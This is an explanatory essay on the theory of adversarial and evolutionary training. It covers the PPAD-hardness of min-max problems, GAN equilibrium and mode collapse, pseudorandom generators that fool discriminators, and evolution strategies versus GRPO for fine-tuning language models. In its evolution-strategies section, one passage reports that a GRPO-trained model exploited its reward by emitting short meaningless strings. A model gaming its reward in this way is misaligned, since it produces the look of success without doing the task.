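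Computer scientists group problems of this kind in a class called PPAD. One such problem involves a map of one-way roads with astronomically many junctions, each with at most one road in and one road out. You start at a junction with a road out but none in. The route from there can never rejoin itself, so it must end somewhere, and the task is to find the end of some route. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction, but following the route may take too long for any computer. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class, including finding Nash equilibria of ordinary two-player games. Nobody has found an efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem.

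Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding these approximate local equilibria is PPAD-hard, but only for games with shared constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's moves. GANs don't have shared constraints, since the generator's weights don't restrict the discriminator's. This difference matters because shared constraints can make otherwise easy games hard to solve.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proved that the problem is also PPAD-hard when the players' constraints are independent of each other. Hardness proofs for games usually make one player imitate the other, which is difficult in a zero-sum game because any gain from imitating gives the other player a reason to avoid being imitated. The new proof allows the imitation to fail, but ensures that any solution of the game also solves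 one of two other PPAD-hard problems.

Several stronger results followed within months:

- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the reliance on unproven beliefs about PPAD. Any algorithm that learns about the objective only by asking for its values and gradients needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables, even at moderate accuracy.
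- In June, much the same team showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) that PPAD-hardness holds even for quadratic objectives in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, treated games with a single variable per player. A deterministic algorithm then needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, so every two extra digits of accuracy cost ten times as many.

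Minimising a single loss is much easier than solving a min-max problem. Gradient descent finds an approximate resting point of the loss in at most about 1/ε² queries, because each good step lowers the loss and the loss cannot fall forever. Bernasconi and Castiglioni trace the difficulty of min-max problems to the lack of any quantity that tracks progress in this way. Their explanation also fits the tendency of adversarial training to cycle.

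These theorems all concern the worst case, and their proofs use artificial hard objectives. The theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every smooth game, but a particular GAN may still train well. I read them as a reason not to expect a general guarantee from a better optimiser alone.

### Proofs that training converges locally

Adam does converge near some equilibria. Feng and colleagues derive the exact step size below which this happens, for games in which the interaction between the players dominates. Near an equilibrium, a set of complex numbers λ describes the motion: the real part of each gives the pull inwards and the imaginary part the speed of rotation. Without momentum (the part of Adam that averages past gradients), the step size *h* must satisfy, for every λ,

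*h* < 2√*c* · |Re λ| / |λ|²

where *c* is a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero. In the *xy* game the real parts are zero, so no step is small enough.

The limit on step size can also be severe when the real parts are not zero. If *c* is 10⁻⁸ and λ is −1 ± 10*i*, the step size must stay below about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the learning rate Feng and colleagues used in their GAN experiments. Those experiments tested a different prediction, that less momentum leads training to regions with smaller gradients. In minimisation, more momentum has this effect. The prediction held on two image collections, and the runs with smaller gradients also tended to produce better images. The theory leaves out the randomness of training on small batches.

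Many GANs keep a running average of the generator's past weights. In *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) penalise the generator when its images differ from those produced with the averaged weights. They prove that this makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally for any positive penalty strength, assuming infinitely small steps. On photographs of faces, adding the penalty improved ProjectedGAN's FID from 3.90 to 3.15 but slightly worsened StyleNAT's, from 2.17 to 2.27.

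### How far trained GANs are from equilibrium

Equilibrium can be tested directly by freezing the trained discriminator and continuing to train the generator. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss could not fall any further. Farnia and Ozdaglar ran this test on three standard GANs, each trained separately on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates. In all six cases the loss fell rapidly and the images lost their quality completely, so the discriminator had been useful only while it was being updated alongside the generator.

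Training can also settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that GANs trained on small image collections rotated around stable resting points that were saddle points of the generator's loss. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, so the generator could have improved against a fixed discriminator.

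Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *UCD*, tried to measure how far a GAN that generates images for a given label is from equilibrium. Its discriminator receives an image together with a label. They argue that near an equilibrium the discriminator should reject a real image paired with a wrong label, so it ought to work as a classifier when an image is tested with each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. For a strong GAN based on R3GAN, the correct label was among the three highest-scoring in only about 10% of cases, and among the top ten in about 20%. After they changed the discriminator, these figures rose to 40% and 55%, and FID improved from 1.86 to 1.47.

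I find these figures suggestive but hard to interpret. At an exact equilibrium, neither the real nor the generated data contain images with wrong labels, so the theory doesn't determine how the discriminator should score such images. The improved discriminator is also trained directly to classify images, which would raise its accuracy even if the game were no closer to equilibrium. The freezing experiment is cruder, but it directly tests whether the game meets the definition of equilibrium.

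### Why the images are good anyway

A GAN with an FID of 1.86 makes good images, however badly its discriminator does on this test. Equilibrium is a property of both networks, but people usually discard the discriminator after training. They need a generator that is close to the data, and it can stay close while the two networks circle the equilibrium. In the Dirac-GAN, if the parameters circle the equilibrium at a radius of 0.01, the generated point always stays within 0.01 of the data.

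Averaging the weights brings training closer still to the equilibrium, because the average of the points on a circle lies near the centre. In the *xy* game, suppose the players update in turn with a step size of 0.1, and a running average of *x* gives 1% weight to each new value. After a while, the average swings only about a tenth as far as *x* itself. Nowinowski and Krawiec cite an earlier analysis which found that averaging also shrinks the cycles in GANs but does not reach the equilibrium. Most leading GANs therefore use the averaged generator as the final model, while the one in training keeps moving.

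A Nash equilibrium may also be the wrong goal. Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest treating a GAN as a game in which the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. The best generator is then the one that does best against the strongest response, and in their bell-curve example it exists even though no Nash equilibrium does. They define a "proximal equilibrium", in which the discriminator may adjust but is penalized for moving far, and prove that the best Wasserstein generator is always part of one.

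Zhang found a case where training can be nearly stable around a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, and where the learned generator still approaches the correct one as the amount of data grows. Explaining why this should happen in practical GANs was an open problem in 2022.

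## If the discriminator is fooled, has the generator learned the data?

Suppose training converges and the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones. If the discriminator could be any function, as the ideal GAN theorem assumes, the generator's distribution would have to equal the data distribution. Real discriminators are networks of limited size, so fooling one does not guarantee that the two distributions match.

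The best-known generator failure is mode collapse, in which the generator's output covers only part of the variety in the data. A GAN trained on handwritten digits might draw convincing 1s and 7s but never a 4. This happens partly because adversarial training tends to cycle. The generator produces only whatever scores highest at the moment, like the two-outcome generator that always chose A, and switches to another narrow set of images once the discriminator learns to reject the first.

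Better training might fix that kind of collapse. But the generator's output can lack variety even after training succeeds, because a discriminator of limited size may not detect the problem.

### A finite list of images can fool a network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider what happens if a generator only ever picks from a fixed list of *m* images, drawn at random from the true distribution. The list is the generator's support, the set of distinct items it can produce. They prove that a discriminator with *p* parameters cannot tell the list from the full distribution, to within an error ε, once *m* reaches about

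*p* log *p* / ε²

The formula leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors. The error is the gap between the discriminator's average output on real data and its average on the list.

The proof works by counting discriminators. For one discriminator chosen in advance, with outputs between 0 and 1, the chance that its average over *m* random images differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2 · exp(−2*m*ε²). There are infinitely many settings of the weights, but similar settings give similar outputs, so it is enough to check roughly (*p*/ε)^*p* of them. The list fools all of these if the chance of failure for each one is small compared with 1/(*p*/ε)^*p*. Taking logarithms gives an *m* of about *p* log(*p*/ε)/ε².

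With a million parameters and an error of 0.1, the formula gives a list of about 1.4 billion images. Far more faces are possible, counting every combination of features, hair, expression, pose and lighting. The formula gives a length that is always sufficient, so a much shorter list may be enough.

More training images would not help the discriminator, because its number of weights limits it. Checking for copies of the training images would not reveal the problem either, since the list need not contain any.

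### What does generalise

The same theorem also contains good news. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance between two distributions μ and ν as the largest gap that any discriminator in a given class can find between them:

*d*(μ, ν) = max over D of |E_μ[D(*x*)] − E_ν[D(*x*)]|

The Wasserstein distance has the same form, but it takes the maximum over all functions with a limited slope, including functions that no network of practical size could compute.

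Training compares samples, not whole distributions, so the distance between samples should reflect the distance between the distributions behind them. With the Wasserstein distance, the two can differ greatly. Arora and colleagues take a bell curve in *d* dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre. When *d* is large, two independent points are usually about 1.4 apart. The Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it came from therefore stays at least 1.1, unless the sample's size grows faster than any fixed power of *d*. Comparing samples would thus make a generator that repeats the training images appear perfect, even though one that had learned the distribution exactly would appear far from the data.

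A sample of about *p* log *p* / ε² images is enough to measure the neural net distance to within ε for every generator that appears during training. So if a generator fools all discriminators of a certain size on the training images, it will fool them on new images too. But two very different distributions can have a neural net distance close to zero, so fooling these discriminators does not mean that the generator has learned the data.

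Even an equilibrium would not show that the generator has learned the data. Arora and colleagues mix about *p* log *p* / ε² generators, each producing nearly the same image every time, and pair the mixture with a discriminator that always outputs 0.5. Neither side can gain more than about ε by changing. A single generator with one extra layer and on the order of *p*² weights can imitate the mixture. Farnia and Ozdaglar's examples of games with no equilibrium don't contradict this, because they concern exact equilibria and generators that cannot match the data.

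### Counting duplicates

These results show that a GAN could train successfully even if its generator's distribution has small support, but not that this happens in real GANs. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested trained GANs with a method based on the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of only 23 people there is about an even chance that two share a birthday.

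The method first generates a sample of *s* images. A program picks out the 20 or so most similar pairs, and a person checks these for duplicates. Repeating this many times shows how large a sample must be to contain a duplicate half the time.

If a generator produces *N* images with equal probability, a sample of size *s* contains *s*(*s* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/*N*. The chance of at least one match is about 1 − exp(−*s*²/(2*N*)), which is one half when *N* is about 0.72 · *s*². Arora and Zhang round this up to *s*².

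The experiments used more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes of 6,000 each. Besides DCGAN, they tested a mixture of three DCGANs, a model called ALI that also learns to map images back to noise, and a Stacked GAN, which had the best quality score on CIFAR-10 at the time.

| GAN | Images | Sample size with a duplicate about half the time | Estimated support, *s*² |
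|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs | Faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | Faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars; frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN | Cats; trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes; birds; deer; ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The DCGAN's estimated support was smaller than its training set. Yet the training images closest to the duplicates were clearly different pictures, so the generator had not simply memorised its data. Arora and Zhang also ran a rough test in which they enlarged only a DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated support grew nearly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, which fits the theory.

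The test has several weaknesses:

- It assumes that the images are about equally likely. If one image had a probability of 10%, a sample of 20 would probably contain it twice, even if the generator could produce billions of others. That would be a fault too, but a different one.
- A GAN's output is continuous, so exact duplicates almost never occur and a person has to decide what counts as one. The face collection shows only about 11,000 people, so 400 real photographs would typically include several pairs of the same person, though in different pictures.
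- It needs sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not apply it to variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, because the faces were too blurry to compare. With a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, the closest matches were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which made up 43 of 900 samples.
- It misses some kinds of collapse. A generator that drew endlessly varied 1s and 7s would produce few duplicates, despite leaving out eight digits.

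The program that picks out similar pairs can also overlook duplicates, in which case the true support is smaller than the estimate.

Recall, a later measure of diversity, falls when a generator leaves out a whole kind of image, such as the missing digits. It is the share of real images that have a generated image close by, as measured on features from a pretrained network. But a generator that only reproduced its training images would score almost perfectly on both recall and FID, so neither score shows how many distinct images a generator can make, and counting duplicates is still useful for that.

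### A generator that no practical discriminator can catch

A discriminator large enough to memorise a finite list would detect a generator that uses one. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, show that even a discriminator much larger than the generator probably can't ensure that the generator has learned the data, unless the discriminator is exponentially large.

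The argument uses pseudorandom generators from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. An efficient test here is a circuit of polynomial size, meaning its number of logic gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Any such test accepts the two kinds of string almost equally often, with a difference that shrinks faster than one over any power of the seed's length.

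The output is still far from random. A 50-bit seed has about 10¹⁵ possible values, so a generator with 200 output bits can produce at most about 10¹⁵ of the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible strings. A count shows that more than 99% of all 200-bit strings differ from every string the generator can produce in more than 40 places.

Chen and colleagues turn a pseudorandom generator into a GAN generator as follows.

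1. **Start with a local generator.** In a local generator, each output bit depends on a fixed number *k* of seed bits, however long the seed is. A design by Oded Goldreich picks *k* seed bits at random for each output bit and applies the same rule each time. One popular rule has *k* = 5. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the first three bits are 1, and flips the answer if the last two bits are both 1.
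2. **Write it as a neural network.** A network with *k* layers and about *k* · 2^*k* units can compute any rule on *k* bits, and neither number grows with the seed. The network's slope also stays limited. Converting an arbitrary pseudorandom generator could give a slope that grows exponentially with depth, which would make the generator more complex than the discriminators it has to fool.
3. **Rule out discriminators.** Suppose a network of polynomial size gave noticeably different average outputs on generated and random strings. Then, for some threshold, asking whether its output exceeds the threshold would separate the two kinds of string. A polynomial-size circuit can carry out that test, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.
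4. **Turn the bits into data.** Reading blocks of bits as binary fractions gives numbers that look uniform between 0 and 1. A second network, H, turns truly uniform numbers into exactly the target data, and the construction feeds it the pseudorandom ones. If a discriminator could spot the difference in the output, then H followed by that discriminator would be a polynomial-size network that spots it in the bits, which step 3 rules out.
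5. **Use ordinary noise as the seed.** GANs usually start from normally distributed numbers. Two extra units per input form a steep ramp that converts nearly every such number to −1 or +1, according to its sign.

With *m* inputs, the generator produces essentially only 2^*m* different outputs. It therefore stays a fixed Wasserstein distance away from any target that 2^*m* points cannot approximate, and Chen and colleagues expect this to include any realistic collection of images. Yet the gap that any discriminator of polynomial size, depth and slope can find is smaller than one over any power of the data's dimension. If H needs only a constant number of layers, so does the generator, which can therefore be much simpler than the discriminators. H produces the target perfectly from true uniform noise, so the failure is not due to networks being unable to produce the target.

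### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist and can stretch *m* bits to at least *m*^*c*, for some *c* greater than 1. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different. The evidence for the assumption is that several broad families of attack provably fail against Goldreich's design.

According to *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025), a known algorithm can recognise the output of local generators in subexponential time if the output is long enough compared with the seed. Subexponential time can still be far more than polynomial, so this algorithm does not refute the assumption. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, described in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing,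 physics*. That hypothesis set a lower limit on the time needed to solve certain problems, but Chen and colleagues' theorem does not use it.

The choice of seed bits for each output bit also affects security. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) gives an attack on local generators whose connections follow a special pattern. The pattern has expansion, meaning that any small group of output bits draws on many different seed bits. Since the attack works anyway, expansion alone does not make a generator secure. The attack does not cover the random connections in Goldreich's design.

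### Proving that a generator fools its discriminators

Chen and colleagues also show that it would be very hard to prove that a particular generator fools even weak discriminators. Suppose someone wrote down a generator that turns *m* uniform numbers into *d* numbers, where *d* is on the order of *m* log *m*. Suppose they also proved, without unproven assumptions, that its output looks uniform to every network with a constant number of layers and slightly more than *d* units. Their proof would imply that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is a long-standing open question.

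TC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a constant number of layers of threshold gates. Each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, much like a unit in a neural network. NC¹ circuits use ordinary logic gates, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

The problem of deciding whether a given string is a possible output of the generator links the two questions. Any circuit that answered correctly much more than half the time on an even mixture of generated and random strings would be a good discriminator. A proof that all small discriminators fail therefore also proves that small threshold circuits cannot solve this problem, and researchers have very few proofs of that kind. The best limit that Chen and colleagues could cite, from 1997, is that a threshold circuit needs slightly more than *n* wires to decide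 whether *n* bits contain an odd number of 1s.

A possible newer result would not close the gap. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers noticed that a paper OpenAI published in November 2026 appears to contain a further proof that general circuits need at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates, for some positive *a*, to tell whether a list contains duplicates. Independent specialists have yet to confirm the proof. If it holds, it will be a major advance for general circuits. But the argument about threshold circuits requires a bound of *n* raised to a power above 1 at each depth, which eventually exceeds *n*(log *n*)^*a*.

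### Would ordinary training find such a generator?

Chen and colleagues tried their construction with a 50-bit seed, 200 output bits and the five-bit rule above. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to tell its output from random bits. On new strings, all four did slightly worse than a discriminator that always answers 0.5.

This experiment is better evidence about how networks train than about the theorem. Four failures don't show that every discriminator would fail, and a large computer could try every value of a 50-bit seed. Counting duplicates would also expose this generator, after about 40 million samples. That number doubles with every two bits added to the seed, so the method soon becomes impractical.

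The construction is a worst case. Chen and colleagues say that ordinary GAN training is very unlikely to produce such a generator, and they suggest that gradient training may favour better-behaved ones. This seems right, so the theorem is a poor guide to how often real GANs fail. But it does show that, in general, we can't conclude that a generator has learned the distribution just because no discriminator can tell its output from the data. That conclusion needs some further fact about the generator, the data or the training.

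The objection is weaker against small supports, because Arora and Zhang found signs of them in GANs trained in the usual way. But their experiments are from 2017, and the estimates may not hold for newer models.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that learning the exact distribution may be too strict a goal. If no efficient test can tell the generated images from real ones, people and any practical software should be able to use them just as well. That argument would apply to the cryptographic generator, but not to a typical GAN, which has only had to fool one discriminator of one size. For example, someone looking through 400 of the DCGAN's faces can notice the duplicates.

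### When fooling the discriminator is enough

For some restricted classes of networks, fooling the discriminator implies learning the distribution. Chen and colleagues cite several such results, but note that the guarantees either weaken quickly as the data's dimension grows or need strong assumptions, such as an invertible generator.

Invertibility helps because the best discriminator depends only on how likely each image is under the data and under the generator. If a moderately sized network can invert the generator, it can recover the noise behind an image and work out how likely the generator was to produce it. A discriminator can then come close to the best one without being enormous, provided that it can also represent the data's probabilities. This approach fails for a pseudorandom generator, because no efficient method can recover its seed.

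For very simple GANs, researchers have proved that gradient methods learn the right distribution in polynomial time. According to Chen and colleagues, those proofs don't cover many of the generators people use, including standard networks with more than one hidden layer.

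## How does selection over a population produce ability without a designer?

When the fitness function is fixed, the main question about an evolutionary algorithm is whether its search finds a good candidate at all.

A typical genetic algorithm builds each new generation of strings as follows.

1. Score every string in the population.
2. Pick two strings at random and make the better one a parent. Do the same again for a second parent.
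3. Recombine the parents by cutting both at the same random point and joining the start of one to the end of the other.
4. Mutate the child by flipping each digit with a small probability, often one divided by the length of the string.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the new population is full, and carry over the best old string.

Suppose fitness is the number of 1s, and the parents are 11101000 and 00100111, which score 4 each. Joining the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second gives 11100111, which scores 6. The other two halves give 00101000, which scores 2. Recombination is as likely to produce the bad child as the good one, but only the good one has much chance of becoming a parent. Later changes therefore start from a string that is already mostly right, and ability accumulates without anyone planning the steps.

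### How long the search takes

The simplest algorithm of this kind has one parent and one child. For strings of 100 binary digits, it copies the parent, flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/100, and replaces the parent with this child unless the child scores worse.

If *i* digits are still 0, the child improves whenever exactly one of them flips and nothing else does. The probability of this is *i* · 0.01 · 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.0037*i*, so the average wait for an improvement is at most 270/*i* evaluations. This bound is under 3 evaluations when every digit is wrong and 270 when one is left. Adding up the bounds shows that setting all 100 digits to 1 takes at most about 1,400 evaluations on average, while there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible strings. The usual textbook bound, *e* · *n* · (ln *n* + 1) for *n* digits, is slightly looser and gives about 1,500.

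This saving depends on the score rising with each correct digit. If one unknown string scored 1 and all the others scored 0, each failed attempt would rule out only one string, so no method would do better than blind search. Averaged over the possible positions of the rewarded string, any method would have to try about half of all strings, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion attempts per second.

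A general theorem guarantees eventual success on both problems. Suppose the algorithm always keeps its best candidate, and mutation can turn any string into any other with probability at least *p* > 0. The chance of missing the best string *t* times in a row is then at most (1 − *p*)^*t*, which shrinks to zero as *t* grows. But flipping all 100 digits at once has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the theorem only limits the average wait to 10²⁰⁰ evaluations, far more than trying every string once would take. The guarantee also depends on keeping the best candidate, because an algorithm that replaces its whole population each generation can find the best string and then lose it.

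### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than another on average over all possible problems. A problem here is any way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates, and all problems count equally. The result holds for methods that never test the same candidate twice, and for any measure of performance based on the scores they find. Even a method that deliberately searches near its worst candidates does as well on average as any other.

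If three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. If A scores 1, four assignments remain. B scores 1 in two of those four, and C also scores 1 in two, so the result for A doesn't help in choosing which to test next.

The theorem matters little in practice because almost all of these assignments have no pattern. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ ways of marking 100-bit strings as good or bad, but programs of up to a million bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ of them. The problems people pose come from this tiny, patterned minority, and in many of them similar candidates have similar scores, which mutation relies on. The theorem does rule out a method that is best for every problem, so if one method beats another, it must be because its way of varying candidates suits the problem.

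### When higher scores lead the wrong way

In a deceptive problem, improvements in the score lead away from the best candidate. Suppose a 100-digit string scores one point for each 1, except that the string of all 0s scores 200. The one-parent algorithm almost certainly reaches the string of all 1s, which scores 100, and can then improve only by flipping every digit at once.

A varied population has more ways to escape a local optimum, but selection reduces variety. If the descendants of one strong candidate double in number each generation, they fill a population of 1,000 in about ten generations. Recombination then mostly combines near-copies and produces little that is new.

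Novelty search removes the score from selection. It records what each candidate did and favours candidates whose behaviour is far from even the most similar earlier behaviour. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who developed the method, tested it on simulated robots in mazes where heading straight for the exit led into dead ends. Backing out of a dead end takes a robot further from the exit, but novelty search can still favour it for reaching somewhere new. On the harder of two mazes, selecting robots for ending up close to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting for novelty succeeded in 39.

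Searching for novelty alone works poorly when candidates can differ in too many ways. Quality-diversity methods therefore use both novelty and score. The best-known one, MAP-Elites, divides the possible descriptions of a candidate into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell.

On the deceptive problem, the archive could have one cell for each of the 101 possible counts of 1s. A string with three 1s then survives even though strings with ninety score far higher, and its descendants can reach two, one and finally none. If the algorithm picks a random occupied cell each time and mutates its occupant, then by the same reasoning as before, it needs at most about 140,000 evaluations on average to find the best string. The method works this well because somebody chose a description that happens to lead to the answer. The archive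 would help much less if its cells were based on, for example, the value of the first few digits.

An archive also provides alternatives when conditions change. In a 2015 experiment by Antoine Cully and colleagues, a damaged six-legged robot found a new way to walk in under two minutes by using such an archive to choose which gaits to try.

### Evolution strategies

When a candidate is a list of numbers, such as the weights of a network, an evolution strategy can use every score in a population, including the bad ones. The original version kept the better of one parent and one child, as the Berlin students did. The modern version tests *N* random perturbations of the current numbers θ and then moves θ by a weighted sum of all of them:

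θ ← θ + α · (1/(*N*σ)) · Σ *F*(θ + σε*ᵢ*) · ε*ᵢ*

Here *F* is the score, each ε*ᵢ* is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, σ sets the size of the perturbations, and α is the step size.

Suppose the score is −θ² and θ = 2, with σ = 0.1 and, for simplicity, only two perturbations, ε = +1 and ε = −1. The perturbed values 2.1 and 1.9 score −4.41 and −3.61. The estimated slope is (−4.41 + 3.61)/(2 · 0.1) = −4, which equals the true slope, −2θ. With α = 0.1, θ moves to 1.6 and the score rises from −4 to −2.56.

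The estimate is exact here because the perturbations form a symmetric pair. The perturbation of +0.1 alone would give −4.41/0.1 = −44.1, since most of its score doesn't depend on the direction of the change. Many versions therefore subtract the population's average score first. Some also divide by the standard deviation, which turns the two scores above into −1 and +1.

With random perturbations, the formula estimates the slope of a smoothed score, which is the score averaged over points around θ. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) explains that this average has a slope even where the score itself jumps. The method can therefore train a network on the number of questions it answers correctly, even though that number changes only in whole steps.

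### Billions of weights

Until recently, researchers mostly used evolution strategies on networks with at most a few million weights, often with populations in the thousands. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30. To save memory, they stored only the random seed for each perturbation and regenerated the perturbation when needed.

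Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, one way to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They trained each model on 200 puzzles and tested it on 2,000 others. For comparison, they used two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

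| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every model with the evolution strategy, but tuned the other methods for each model. They also trained a model to give short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they penalised it for departing from the original model. With the evolution strategy, it never did. But this experiment used two questions for training and eight for testing, so it is weak evidence that evolution strategies generally resist such exploits.

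Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same population size on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight model-task pairs, mostly by 3 or 4 points. On Countdown, the evolution strategy reached 53.0% against GRPO's 56.4% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 15.2% against 37.6% with Llama-3.2-1B.

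Most of the disagreement comes from GRPO's scores. For the Llama model, the two teams got similar results with the evolution strategy, 16.8% and 15.2%, but GRPO's score rose from 14.5% to 37.6%. For the Qwen model, GRPO's score rose from 14.8% to 56.4%. The two teams measured accuracy somewhat differently, but gaps this large suggest that GRPO worked badly in the original experiments.

A third team also found the evolution strategy ahead, but by smaller margins. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and with an evolution strategy that used a population of 30, and tuned both methods. After 300 updates, the evolution strategy scored 78.6% on Countdown against 74.5% for GRPO, 74.0% against 68.8% on mathematics, 76.5% against 74.9% on chemistry, and 88.1% against 86.6% on yes-or-no reading questions. Together, the studies support rough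 parity on such tasks better than the large advantage first reported.

### Why thirty perturbations are enough

Thirty random directions can't give an accurate gradient in a space of billions of dimensions. Part of the explanation may be that good models are common near a pretrained one, so a few of the thirty are improvements and the update moves towards them. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, showed that this can't be the full explanation. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles, the parent kept improving even though all 30 perturbed models scored worse than it for most of the run.

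One explanation starts from the fact that random perturbations in a very high-dimensional space all have nearly the same length. Once the parent is fairly good, moving that far in any direction lowers the score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences still show, though noisily, which directions are better.

The update is much shorter than the perturbations. Averaging 30 of them preserves the part that points along the gradient but shrinks the irrelevant part by a factor of √30. With Dailey and colleagues' settings (σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005), the update is about an eleventh as long as a perturbation. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the update's loss is about 120 times smaller. If each perturbed model loses 10 points this way, the update loses less than 0.1, which a small gain along the gradient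 outweighs.

Smaller perturbations did produce some models better than the parent, but training was slower because tiny irregularities in the score obscured the differences between directions. Following only the best of the 30 directions also worked less well than averaging them all.

Larger models may need even fewer perturbations. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Cutting the population from 64 perturbations to 16 reduced the training score by 3.5 points for the model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.3 points for the one with 3 billion. But the larger model was already scoring about 90%, which left less room for a difference.

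Sarkar and colleagues found that training a small language model from random weights required large populations. They used populations of up to 1,048,576, with perturbations built from pairs of short random lists, which take far less memory and computation than a separate random number for every weight. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under a simplified model, this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a layer 4,096 units wide. The small populations above therefore depend on what the pretrained model can already do.

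### Finding more of the answers

If a program can check a model's answers, a user can sample many and keep any that is correct. Pass@*k* measures the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, also from Qiu's laboratory, compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using a population of 32. Reinforcement learning often gave the better first answer, but the evolution strategy usually overtook it within a few samples. On three mathematics tests, they also counted the problems a 7-billion-weight model could solve only after training (gained) and only before it (lost). The model trained with the evolution strategy gained 84 and lost 24, while a publicly available model trained with reinforcement learning had gained 52 and lost 106.

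A separate group, Ba and colleagues, found a similar pattern with a population of 32. The first three rows show averages over six tasks after training on GSM8K, and the last row shows the average over four mathematics tests after training on harder problems.

| Model | Pass@1: before / GRPO / evolution strategy | Pass@32: before / GRPO / evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
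| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

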